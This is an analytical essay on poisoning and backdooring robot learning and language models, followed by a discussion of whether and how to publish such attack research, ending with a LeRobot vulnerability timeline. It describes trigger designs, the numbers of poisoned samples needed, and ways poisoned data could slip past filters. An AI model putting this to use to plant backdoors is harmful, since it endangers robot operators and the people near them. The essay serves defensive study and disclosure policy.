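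An outsider could probably upload bad demonstrations easily but would find it harder to get a particular developer to use them. A download count doesn't show how many people trained a system on them.

Some robots also don't learn from data that an outsider can alter. In *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out that many robots use commercial models, called over the internet, for planning and perception. An attacker cannot reach those models' training data, so they consider ordinary data poisoning infeasible there. That may be a little strong, because an attacker might be able to poison the sources the provider collects data from. But the attacker would have to get past the provider's filtering without knowing which robots use the model. A hobbyist who trains smolVLA on community recordings is much more exposed.

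There is very little evidence on whether filtering would stop poisoned demonstrations. Bühler and Schutera leave dataset auditing to future work and call it an open question how few poisoned episodes an auditor could detect. A simple script that looks for recordings in which nothing happens would probably find their poisoned episodes. An attacker who knew about the script could make the episodes look more like normal work, though this might make them less effective.

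Guo and colleagues tested some defences, including trimming parts of the trained network and compressing the camera images, and their backdoor survived. These methods came from work on image recognition, and it isn't surprising that compression didn't stop a trigger that isn't in the image. They also act on the model or its inputs after the model has been trained on the bad data, so the tests don't show what a curator checking the recordings before training would have noticed.

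### Three episodes or 230?

Real training collections are much bigger than 320 episodes. Bühler and Schutera estimated how many poisoned episodes an attack on the 22,900-episode LeRobot community collection would need. They rounded three episodes in 323 to 1% and applied that share to the whole collection, which gave about 230 episodes, or roughly five datasets at the collection's average of 48 episodes each. The attacker wouldn't need a robot, because the method reuses existing recordings.

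The researchers say nobody knows whether the attack would work at that scale. There are at least three reasons to doubt it. The projection assumes that the *share* of poisoned data determines whether the attack works. It also extends a result from one brick on one table to a mixture of tasks, cameras and instructions. Finally, the last round of training before the test included the poisoned data, whereas someone who downloads a poisoned base model would usually train it further on clean recordings.

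Work on language models makes the assumption about shares look doubtful. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a cue. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

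Larger models normally train on more data, so that comparison changes both model size and the amount of data. Souly and colleagues dealt with this partly by training the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the outcome still depended on the number of poisoned documents. They found the same pattern when they briefly trained existing models further to plant a more dangerous backdoor, which made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

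The number of poisoned episodes an attacker needs, $k$, may depend on the number of episodes in the robot dataset, $N$. If the attack's success depends on the share of episodes that are poisoned, then $k = pN$ for some fixed rate $p$. If it depends on the number of poisoned episodes, $k$ stays at some constant $k_0$ however large $N$ gets. Based on Bühler and Schutera's result, an attacker would need about 230 poisoned episodes in the community collection under the first rule and three under the second. This difference matters to both attackers and anyone trying to filter the data.

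The robot experiments so far can't show whether an attack requires a fixed number of poisoned examples or a fixed share of the dataset, because the datasets are all small. Poisoning three episodes in 323, two demonstrations in 202 or roughly ten recordings in 100 is consistent with either rule.

An episode is also a very different unit from a document. Episodes in the community collection average about 460 frames, so three of them could contain well over a thousand training examples. Bühler and Schutera's model trained for 40,000 steps on 323 episodes, so it probably trained on each of them many times. With a pool of 22,900, a model would train on each episode far less often unless the developer trained it for much longer. If the poison's effect depends on how often the model trains on it, three episodes might well be too few, even if the rule for language models holds.

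Later training can also weaken an attack that worked in the laboratory. Souly and colleagues kept training some of their poisoned models on clean text and found that the backdoor slowly weakened, by an amount that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In a similar test by Huang, Chen and colleagues on a simulated robot, the attack's success rate fell from 86.4% to 73.4% after 5,000 steps of clean training, and the robot's ordinary performance fell by five points. A backdoor can therefore survive a fair amount of clean training. Adapting a base model to a new robot arm in a new kitchen changes the model in other ways, and might erase more or less of the backdoor.

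Anthropic, the AI company that ran the language-model study with two British institutes, said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argued that attackers' main difficulty had always been getting any material into the training data, rather than getting enough of it in. If that is also true of robots, whether a developer trains on the attacker's datasets matters more than the difference between three and 230 episodes.

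An experiment could test whether an attack on robots depends on the number of poisoned episodes or on their share of the dataset, without involving a public hub. Researchers would train the same model on, say, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 clean episodes, add the same few counts of poisoned episodes to each dataset, and repeat every training run several times. If the number matters, plotting the attack's success against it will give roughly the same curve for all three datasets, whereas if the share matters, the curves will line up only when plotted against the percentage. To be convincing, the experiment would need to cover varied tasks and robots, and give each model a round of clean training on a new task before testing it on a real arm. Testing on an arm is feasible, since Bühler and Schutera's 360 trials took three hours at most, not counting the time to reset the brick.

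### Triggering the backdoor

The experiments differ a lot in what an attacker needs to present the trigger. Kalra and colleagues' attacker can alter the camera image while the car drives, and anyone with that much access could probably cause a crash without a backdoor.

Bühler and Schutera's trigger is a word in the instruction. It worked at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence, although the poisoned episodes always had it in the same place. But the owner of a hobby arm usually types the instructions, and an attacker has no obvious way to add a word to them. A robot that takes spoken orders from the public would be easier to trigger.

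The attacker in *State Backdoor* is a maintenance technician who sets the arm's starting position during routine servicing. Guo and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that such robots tend to work in closed workshops, where even an attacker with a visual trigger would need help from someone on the staff. This is a fair point, but a technician who wanted to cause harm could do so without a backdoor, for example by loosening a bolt, though a backdoor might be harder to trace to them.

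Everyday objects are the most worrying triggers because anyone who can leave a cup on a table can use one. Huang, Chen and colleagues used a blue cup as the trigger on a real robot arm, and it disrupted the robot's task in 72 of 80 trials.

Some poisoning needs no trigger. The tampered 3D models that Xu and colleagues studied teach the robot a slightly wrong shape for an object. The robot performs well in the simulator, which contains the same wrong shape, but handles the real object poorly. On physical hardware, success fell by an average of 62 percentage points across three objects. The attacker needs to do nothing more after uploading the file, but the operator will see the failures as soon as the robot starts work and may well take it out of service.

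### From failure to harm

Kalra and colleagues' experiment includes the clearest demonstration that near-total control over one of a system's actions can be almost harmless or ruinous, depending on how well the attacker times it. They allowed themselves to use the trigger up to 100 times per drive. When they used it at random moments, the average score fell only from 833 to 795, because a burst of acceleration on a straight road does little damage. When they used it where accelerating was clearly wrong, such as on a sharp bend, the score fell to about −4,700, with very large variation between drives. A less conspicuous trigger did much less damage even with good timing, lowering the score from 858 to 577.

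The arm experiments measure failed tasks, but the seriousness of a failure depends on the task. Locking up is a nuisance when the arm is in front of a toy brick but dangerous when it is holding a pan of hot oil. Guo and colleagues warn that a backdoored robot could press too hard on fragile things or move unpredictably towards people, but they recorded only whether the block reached the bin. Injury would also depend on the robot's strength and on safeguards outside the model, such as force limits, fences and emergency stops. A poisoned model can't switch off a limit built into the motors, though it can still do damage within that limit.

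Expensive disruption is a more plausible result than a robot carrying out a whole harmful task of the attacker's choosing. Most of these attacks could make a robot fail on command if the earlier steps worked, and stopping a production line costs money even if nobody is hurt. Making a real arm complete a task chosen by the attacker succeeded in 46 of 80 trials, but the attacker also controlled the training.

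### The lack of confirmed cases

The robotics papers discussed here argue from experiments, and none relies on a confirmed poisoning of demonstrations in an operational system. Bühler and Schutera come closest to citing a real incident. They mention malicious text seeded across the internet that reportedly influenced Grok, a commercial chatbot, but their source is a social media post. Even if the account is right, it concerns a language model and web text. A systematic search of incident records, including the research organisation MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, would be a firmer basis for saying that no robot has been attacked this way.

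Even a thorough search that found no poisoning incidents would be weak evidence that none had happened. A backdoor that nobody has triggered yet leaves no incident to report, and an operator who tests the robot without the trigger has no reason to suspect anything. If the trigger does appear, the result looks like one more failure from a machine that fails often. Bühler and Schutera's clean arm missed half the time. To confirm a poisoning publicly, somebody would have to notice a pattern in the failures, trace it to particular recordings and publish the finding.

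Let $d$ be the chance that a poisoning would have been reported by now if one had happened. Finding no reports should multiply the odds that one has happened by $1-d$. For someone who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance, the absence of reports lowers it to about 9.5% if $d$ is 5%, and to about 1% if $d$ is 90%.

For a dormant backdoor in a hobbyist's robot arm, $d$ is probably close to the low end. It should be much higher for poisoning that makes robots fail all day or injures people, because people investigate failures like that. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore mildly reassuring about crude sabotage but very weak evidence about backdoors. It would be stronger evidence if developers recorded which datasets went into each model and kept copies, so that anyone investigating a strange failure could check them.

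## Whether publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Nearly everything in a poisoning paper is dual use, meaning it can help people protect a system or attack one, so researchers can't use that label to decide whether to publish. For example, if a paper reports that three bad episodes disabled a robot arm, a curator learns to look for small batches of odd recordings, but a saboteur also learns that three may be enough.

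*Uplift* is how much more an attacker can do with a publication than without it. Suppose an attacker has a chance $q_0$ of pulling off an attack this year without the paper and a chance $q_1$ with it. The uplift is

$$u = q_1 - q_0$$

and if a successful attack does harm $s$, publication adds $s \cdot u$ to the harm to expect from that attacker. Both chances have to describe the world before defenders respond to the paper. Otherwise part of the benefit of publishing would already be hidden in the measure of its cost.

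Severity ($s$) and uplift ($u$) are easy to confuse, because a paper about a severe attack seems dangerous even if it tells attackers little they don't already know. For example, a hypothetical paper on making an industrial arm hit people might describe an attack that does 100 units of harm, but that saboteurs already know about, so the paper raises their chance of success only from 30% to 31%. Another hypothetical paper, on spoiling a day's production, might describe a new attack that does 10 units of harm, and raise the chance from 1% to 20%. The expected harm a paper adds per attacker is severity times uplift, which is 1 unit for the paper on injuries and 1.9 for the paper on spoiled production.

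### The usual case for publishing

In the ethics statement of *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) make the usual argument for publication. Their attack is a short phrase in a prompt that makes certain language models lose information from earlier in their input. Despite the paper's title, it does not alter the training data. They argue that publication lets developers assess the risk and design sturdier models, and that withholding the result would leave practitioners unaware of threats that "determined adversaries could independently discover".

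The argument has three premises:

1. Attackers would find the flaw anyway.
2. Defenders would not act without publication.
3. Defenders can act on what they learn.

Publishing a flaw does little harm if attackers would find it anyway. The benefit depends on whether defenders need the publication and can act on it. If either condition fails, there is little benefit to offset even a small harm.

### Would attackers find it anyway?

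How much publishing helps attackers depends a lot on who they are. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have discovered it. A disgruntled contributor with some programming experience may gain a great deal from a poisoning paper, even if a state intelligence agency would gain almost nothing. Showing that the agency didn't need the paper therefore doesn't establish whether it would help the contributor.

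The argument that attackers would find a flaw anyway leaves out when they would find it. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) sets out a hypothetical case in which researchers know that attackers will need at least nine months to discover a flaw and at least a year to have a working attack, but can't predict when, or whether, either will happen. Publishing immediately could save attackers that year. The loss is small if defenders would need only a month to fix the flaw, but if they would need three years, publishing gives attackers a long head start.

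One excuse for publishing is that another laboratory will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise each of five laboratories can justify publishing by pointing to the other four, even if all five would prefer that nobody did. Their advice seems right for a conference or a funder, whose rules affect many papers. It is less convincing for a single researcher whose rival has already posted the result, since withholding it then protects very little.

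Some poisoning attacks are easier than others to discover without reading a paper about them. Bühler and Schutera's attack on the brick-moving arm reuses existing recordings, and somebody who understood behavioural cloning could probably come up with the basic idea in an afternoon. Designing an object optimised against the internals of a robot model, as Huang, Chen and colleagues did, takes much more expertise. However, an attack that is easy to rediscover also tends to be easy to copy, so a paper about it can still do harm by reaching many more people who would never have thought of it.

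### Would defenders act without a paper?

One objection to publishing is that researchers can tell defenders privately. Some defenders may not need to be told. Shevlane and Dafoe note that when the defender is a large technology company, its own researchers may be the most likely to discover the problem independently.

There are two decent arguments for publishing a flaw rather than only warning defenders privately. The first is that private warnings won't reach everyone when demonstrations are pooled, because many of the defenders are strangers, such as someone who downloaded a base model last spring and is now training a robot arm with it. The second is that people who do get a private warning can ignore it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an economic model of software disclosure by Arora and colleagues, in which a coordinator sets a deadline for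 making a flaw public and the vendor decides when to release a fix. In the model, the best deadline falls between immediate publication and indefinite delay. It gives the vendor time to write the fix, and the prospect of publication makes the vendor start sooner.

Forethought's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the danger that somebody could poison a future AI system so that it secretly serves one person's interests. It suggests building deliberately alarming examples of such systems in the hope of pushing AI companies towards better security. It also recommends starting before the danger is real, because some defences take years to put in place. For example, if research showed that defenders can only win by keeping a tamper-proof record of all their training data, companies would need to begin building that record well in advance.

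The argument from pressure is a good reason to publish something, but not obviously the full method. The finding alone could embarrass a dataset host into acting, though a company that wants to dismiss it can say that nobody has shown how the attack works. How much detail it takes to make an organisation act is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a large company and a volunteer project.

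### Can defenders use what they learn?

Publishing a flaw is most useful when it can be fixed quickly, and many flaws in learning systems can't be. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that even basic countermeasures, such as checking for invalid inputs and updating software to close a hole, ran into serious difficulties when the software contained learned models. If a neural network makes a robot arm freeze when it hears a certain word, a programmer can't find and correct the faulty line as they could in an ordinary program.

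Even in ordinary software, a defender who knows about a flaw may not manage to fix it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents flawed programs and asked them either to exploit the flaw or to repair it. On 209 flaws that were already public, an agent using GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and one using Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. A third agent, using GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded in slightly more repairs (175) than attacks (161), though the difference could be due to chance.

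The researchers also built five test environments around flaws whose solutions were not public. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. The researchers then let attackers respond to repairs. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because the attacker also won a round if the repair broke the program. The rounds also continued the same sessions, so they amount to far fewer than 117 independent trials. The result of a separate check was more moderate. After a defender had stopped the original exploit, at least one other tested exploit still worked in 92 of 524 cases, or about 18%. The study measures what AI agents can do with a flaw, not whether human attackers read publications, but it does suggest that defenders can know about a flaw and still be far from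 safe.

Some evidence also supports the premise. Telling the agents roughly where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments and made no difference in the other two, so details can help defenders. Le Mercier and colleagues followed their attack with a detector for it, which scored 99.3% on a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms. The score fell to 91.6% on triggers with an unfamiliar structure, and they tested the detector only on screening job applications. The published attack did lead to a usable defence, but the same team produced both and could in principle have built the detector before publishing the attack.

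### The offence-defence balance

Scholars of international relations use "offence-defence balance" to mean how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the term to knowledge, to mean how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders. They consider only security, so a paper that helps attackers more than defenders may still deserve publication for its benefits to science or economic growth.

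Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model from the AI company OpenAI. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. It called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics drew on the same field. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that holding it back was pointless, and one of them objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe criticize both sides for borrowing their ideas from a field with unusual features.

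The table below condenses the factors they name. The right-hand column applies them to pooled robot demonstrations, which they don't discuss.

| Factor | Question | Pooled robot demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Possession without the paper | Would attackers or defenders have got the knowledge anyway? | Likely for crude attacks, less likely for optimised triggers |
| Ability to apply it | Can readers understand the paper, and what else do they need? | Uploading bad episodes is easy, but getting a particular developer to train on them is hard |
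| Transferability | Does knowledge meant for one side help the other? | A published filter shows attackers what to avoid |
| Effort on solutions | How many more people will work on a defence? | Unknown |
| Availability of solutions | Can any defence work well? | Screening and better records might help, but hardly anyone has tested them |
| Cost of spreading a solution | Can one organisation impose it, or must thousands of people act? | A hub can change its upload rules in a day but can't recall copies |

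Most of these factors favour disclosing software flaws, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 paper in which a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master-key systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of his own field. Research on enriching uranium in the 1960s is a more extreme case, since plans for a centrifuge don't help defenders build bunkers.

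Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI research often resembles research on locks more than research on software, mainly because people misuse AI by exploiting social habits, which are hard to change. For example, criminals once faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's trust in familiar voices. Detection may not solve this problem. When Grover's developers used a detector to filter the fake news their system wrote, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

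This argument doesn't fully apply to poisoning, because it concerns people who use AI to attack society, whereas a poisoner attacks the AI. A dataset host can start screening uploads by changing its own software centrally, without any change in social habits. Models that people have already downloaded are harder to fix because, like locks, they don't update automatically. A poisoning paper might therefore help defenders on balance if most robots ran on a few companies' servers, and attackers if most ran on old downloaded models.

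### How many extra attacks can publication afford?

A small calculation makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that $b$ attacks would happen without publication, that publication causes $a$ extra ones, and that every attack does the same harm. Suppose also that, because of the publication, defenders stop a fraction $d$ of all attacks, including those that would have happened anyway. Without publication $b$ attacks succeed, and with it $(b+a)(1-d)$ do. Publication lowers harm when

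$$(b+a)(1-d) < b, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad b\,d > a(1-d).$$

Dividing by $b(1-d)$ gives the largest proportional rise in attacks that publication can afford, which is $d/(1-d)$:

| Share of attacks stopped because of publication | Break-even rise in attacks |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured $a$, $b$ or $d$ for poisoned demonstrations. But the table shows that a modest defence offsets only a modest increase in attacks, while a very good defence can offset a very large one.

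Under this formula, the case for publishing is weakest when the attack is new. If $b$ is zero, nobody would have attacked without the paper, and even one extra attack makes things worse unless the defence is perfect. The robotics literature cites no confirmed poisoning of demonstrations in a system in use, so $b$ may be very small now. Justifying publication then means arguing that $b$ will grow, for instance because robots will become more common and more worth attacking. That is plausible, and it is roughly the reason Forethought gives for working on poisoning early, but it means the case for publishing today depends mostly on a prediction about future attacks.

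The biggest omission is delay. Attackers can start using a paper on the day it appears, whereas defenders need time. If attacks arrive evenly over a period $T$, and the defence starts working only after a delay $L$, the share of attacks stopped falls from $d$ to

$$d\left(1 - \frac{L}{T}\right).$$

If a defence that stops half of all attacks were ready immediately, publication could double the number of attempted attacks over five years without increasing the number that succeed. If the defence takes two years to arrive, it stops 30% of attacks over the whole period, and attempts can rise by only about 43% before more succeed. If it takes four years, the figures are 10% and about 11%. Backdoors make the delay more harmful, because a filter that arrives in the second year does nothing about a model that somebody poisoned in the first.

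The calculation leaves out other things that could push the answer either way:

- Extra attackers may be less skilled than the original ones and do less harm per attempt.
- Attackers who meet a good filter may switch to another attack, so some of the attacks that defenders "stop" happen in a different form.
- Defences have costs. A strict filter might reject honest hobbyists' recordings along with the poisoned ones.
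- Defenders might have developed part of the defence anyway, and $d$ should include only what they did because of the publication.

### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues study delay in much more detail, using a game between an AI company, a defender and an attacker. The game is about releasing AI models that can find and exploit software flaws, not about publishing papers. Both raise the same kind of question, because someone decides when attackers and defenders each get access to something dual-use.

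In Landolt and colleagues' game, the attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Each round lasts a week, and each side can try one step per round. If a step has a chance $\kappa$ of succeeding in any round, it takes $1/\kappa$ rounds on average. With their rates for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, the attacker needs about seven rounds to find a single flaw and build an exploit for it, and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. The patch then takes another nine rounds to reach everyone.

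Giving both sides a better model at the same time barely helps the defender. When both move from GPT-4o, the oldest model in the comparison, to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defender's losses fall only from 13.8 to 13.2 on the game's scale. The defender benefits much more from having a better model than the attacker has. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only the previous model, losses drop to 9.5 and attacks to 0.26 per round.

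The exact numbers are not very reliable, because GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates by playing all five experts on a panel, and the researchers chose how heavily to penalize delay. The recommended head start of 24 weeks depends on those choices, and the researchers say it should not be read as precise. The attacker's lead depends on the estimated rates as well as on the defender having more steps. With the rates for GPT-4o, the defender would take about 35 rounds on average to ship a patch, and the attacker about 39 to produce an exploit.

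The general lesson probably carries over to poisoning papers, because defenders again need more time than attackers. An attacker can alter some recordings and upload them within days. A dataset host has to design a filter, check that it doesn't remove legitimate recordings, and run it over the whole existing collection, and developers may then have to retrain their models. Publishing to everyone on the same day therefore usually favours the attacker.

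Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which giving defenders a head start works for software: attackers don't already know the flaw, defenders can fix it before attackers rediscover it, and attackers can't quickly turn the fix itself into an attack. The last condition is getting harder to meet, because the time from patch to working exploit has shrunk from days or weeks to hours. Defences against poisoning have a similar problem, because an attacker can practise against a filter whose code is public, adjusting the bad recordings until they pass. Forethought suggests that if such practice gives attackers a large advantage, companies should keep some details of their filters and audits to a small group. In that case, publishing a defence could help attackers more than publishing the attack would.

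### Do attackers use published research?

In software, attackers clearly do make use of disclosed flaws. Bilge and Dumitraş's 2012 study *Before We Knew It* examined flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, and found that the volume of attacks using them rose by up to 100,000-fold afterward. Because some attackers already knew of these flaws, the rise is also evidence against the argument that disclosure matters little since attackers would find a flaw anyway. However, the number of attacks doesn't measure the damage, since many of the later attacks would have hit machines whose owners had installed the fix.

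There is little evidence that disclosure helps defenders. Landolt and colleagues cite Rescorla (2005), who found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws substantially improves software. They also cite a model by Canann in which disclosure helps only if attackers would have attacked even without it and enough users install the fix.

For machine learning, the older evidence suggests that attackers make little use of the academic literature. Evtimov and colleagues reported in 2020 that crude attacks on deployed systems were more likely than the sophisticated ones researchers studied, and just as hard to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023 in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (a gradient is a mathematical quantity that many academic attacks use to find a model's weak points). They argued that real attackers rely on simple tactics, and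 that security staff had therefore not prioritised defences against academic attacks.

If that still holds, a paper about an elaborate attack gives attackers little help, because hardly anyone will carry it out. This is less reassuring for poisoned demonstrations, since some of the published attacks are simple tactics. Both papers also predate AI agents that can read a paper and write the code for it. Such agents may have considerably widened Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

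The Poison Fountain campaign is the closest thing to a case of published poisoning research prompting an attempted attack. In January 2026, the technology news site The Register reported that the campaign's anonymous organisers were asking website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. The organisers reportedly took inspiration from the study by Anthropic and two British institutes that found a few hundred documents could be enough to poison a language model.

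This is one news report based on the organisers' own account of their motives, and it doesn't show that the campaign damaged any model. They might have started the campaign without the study, since opposition to AI companies' use of web data is older than the paper. Still, the report is quite specific about where the idea came from. The organisers also seem to have taken encouragement from the paper more than technique, because they learned from it that a small group might have an effect. Researchers who estimate uplift by asking whether an attacker could copy their method would miss this encouragement.

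When Anthropic announced the result in October 2025, it acknowledged that publishing might encourage people to try such attacks, but gave reasons for going ahead. It described poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because attackers must commit to their poisoned documents first and defenders can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. It wanted defenders not to be surprised by attacks they had thought impossible, and to build defences that work even when the number of poisoned documents stays constant as datasets grow. It also thought the result was less useful to attackers, because their main obstacle was still getting access to the training data.

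The point about inspection is fair for a company that keeps its training data and has staff to examine it, but much weaker for someone who downloads a robot model and never sees the recordings it was trained on. Anthropic may have been right that the finding didn't make access any easier for attackers. But Poison Fountain sought access by recruiting many website owners, and a finding that small contributions matter is a good recruiting message. If the organisers' account is accurate, the study increased $a$ in the break-even calculation by an unknown amount. Whether it increased $d$ enough to compensate depends on what AI companies changed in their data filtering, which they rarely publish.

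### Attack papers and defence papers

Publishing an attack does more good if somebody then works on the defence. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field's incentives favour attack research instead. He counted the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, classified each by its main contribution and removed duplicates. This left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. He could also calculate the attack-to-defence ratio for 15 of a further 21 surveys, and it averaged 2.15.

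The imbalance between attack and defence papers varies by venue. The works cited in the 16 reviews include 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers from security venues, while the split for AI venues is close to even, at 332 and 297. Three big machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) had slightly more defence papers than attack papers.

The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on two of the 16 reviews and surveys. One, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The other, on certified robustness, a family of defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Leaving out the first lowers the ratio to about 1.1, and leaving out only the second raises it to about 1.9, both before removing duplicates. Judging by their titles, none of the reviews or surveys is mainly about poisoning or robot learning,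 so the ratio in those areas could be quite different.

Zhang's explanation for the imbalance is more persuasive than the count. An attack paper succeeds if its attack breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but a defence has to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to beat it, without making the model noticeably worse. Researchers with limited time and careers to consider will often choose the attack. Academics can also demonstrate an attack in a laboratory, while a working defence may need engineers to change a production system.

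Zhang considers two objections. The first is that researchers must map threats before defending against them, so a young field should produce more attacks. He accepts this for some areas but notes that the gap widened as the field grew, although it appears to narrow after 2022, which he attributes mostly to reviews lagging behind recent work. The second is that the shortage lies in turning known defences into working products, which a count of papers can't measure, and that companies may use defences they never publish. Zhang grants much of this too and proposes no specific remedy.

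The objection about mapping threats still has some force for poisoned demonstrations, since the experiments on real robot arms are few and recent. But the next most useful paper would probably be a test of detection rather than another trigger. Researchers could mix existing poisoned episodes into a realistic collection and measure how many a curator catches and how many honest recordings the curator discards by mistake. This would give the first actual estimate of $d$ and require very little new attack research.

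## Whom to tell when the flaw lies in a learning method

Researchers can give defenders a head start only if they know who the defenders are. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser can report it to the browser's maker, whose contact address takes a few minutes to find. A researcher who learns that three bad recordings can disable a robot arm has no equivalent contact, because the flaw lies partly in a training method that thousands of people use and nobody owns.

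### How software security does it

Koch, Hartung and colleagues, in *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research*, describe three ways of reporting a flaw. In private disclosure, the researcher tells whoever is responsible and never publishes. Attackers learn nothing from this, but the responsible party can ignore the report. In full disclosure, the researcher publishes everything immediately, which puts pressure on the responsible party but gives attackers a period in which they know about the flaw and nobody has fixed it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between the two. It usually goes like this:

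1. **Private report.** The researcher sends the owner a description of the flaw, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. **Confirmation.** The owner reproduces the flaw and agrees that it is real.
3. **Fix.** The owner writes and tests a repair.
4. **Embargo.** Both sides keep quiet while this goes on, up to a deadline.
5. **Publication.** The owner releases the fix, and the researcher publishes the details. If the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher publishes anyway.

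The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, normally gives vendors 120 days to fix them, according to disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter promoting legal protection for security researchers.

Responsible disclosure assumes that the flawed technology has an identifiable owner, that the owner can fix it, and that the fix can reach users in a limited time. If no fix is coming, the embargo has no natural end, and the researcher must again choose between permanent secrecy and full disclosure.

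### A flaw in the LeRobot library

LeRobot, the free library behind much of the pooled robot data, recently had an ordinary software flaw. The library lets people run a trained policy on a powerful computer and connect the robot to it over a network. The code for this unpacked incoming messages with pickle, a Python format that can carry commands as well as data, without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the computer over the network could therefore run their own commands on it.

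The flaw has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of software flaws. The official record, VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The dates below come from that record, a report by The Hacker News (2026), and the maintainers' release announcement, Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026).

| Date | Event |
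|---|---|
| December 2025 | A researcher using the name chenpinji reports the flaw |
| January 2026 | The LeRobot team acknowledges the risk and says that part of the code needs an almost complete rewrite |
| 6 February | VulnCheck, a security company, reserves a CVE number |
| 27 February | The flaw becomes public, according to the record |
| 23 April | VulnCheck publishes the record and credits Valentin Lobstein, who found the flaw independently |
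| 24 April | The US cybersecurity agency CISA notes that demonstration attack code exists and that attackers could automate the attack |
| Late April | The flaw is still unpatched, with a fix planned for version 0.6.0 |
| 7 July | Hugging Face announces version 0.6.0 |

NIST's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), the US government's entry for the flaw, has the same date as VulnCheck's record, so the cataloguing was quick.

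The flaw suited coordinated disclosure because LeRobot has named maintainers, they knew which code was at fault, and users can install a new version. But more than six months passed between the first report and the release that was supposed to contain the fix, and the flaw was public for the last 130 days of that time. Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, explained that LeRobot had been "primarily a research and prototyping tool" and that the team hadn't focused much on security in deployment. That is a reasonable answer from a small open-source project, and researchers who report poisoned recordings to similar projects can expect to hear it too.

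It also isn't certain that version 0.6.0 fixed the vulnerability. The record lists versions up to 0.5.1 as affected, which is consistent with a fix in 0.6.0, but VulnCheck last updated it two weeks before that release. Hugging Face announced hundreds of bug fixes but didn't say whether this was one of them. It also advised anyone who needs an older version of one robot model to stay on 0.5.1, the last version listed as affected. This advice is harmless for people who never run a policy over a network, but those who do would not learn of the risk from the announcement.

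### A vulnerability, a weakness or a poisoned dataset

The flaw in LeRobot has its own number in the record, where it is also listed under a general type of programming mistake, unpacking data from an untrusted source. LeRobot's maintainers can fix the flaw in their program, but this type of mistake will turn up again in other programs, and nobody can fix it in general.

Poisoning research needs the same distinction between vulnerabilities and weaknesses, plus a third category. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a particular product, while a *weakness* is a property of a method that many products use. For example, behavioural cloning copies whatever is in its recordings, so any system that uses the method can learn a backdoor from poisoned recordings. The third category is a particular poisoned dataset or model that people are already downloading.

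| Finding | Who can act | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability in one product | The library's maintainers or the robot's maker | Release a corrected version |
| | Operators | Install it |
| Weakness of a learning method | Dataset hosts | Screen uploads and record where they came from |
| | Library maintainers | Build checks into the training software |
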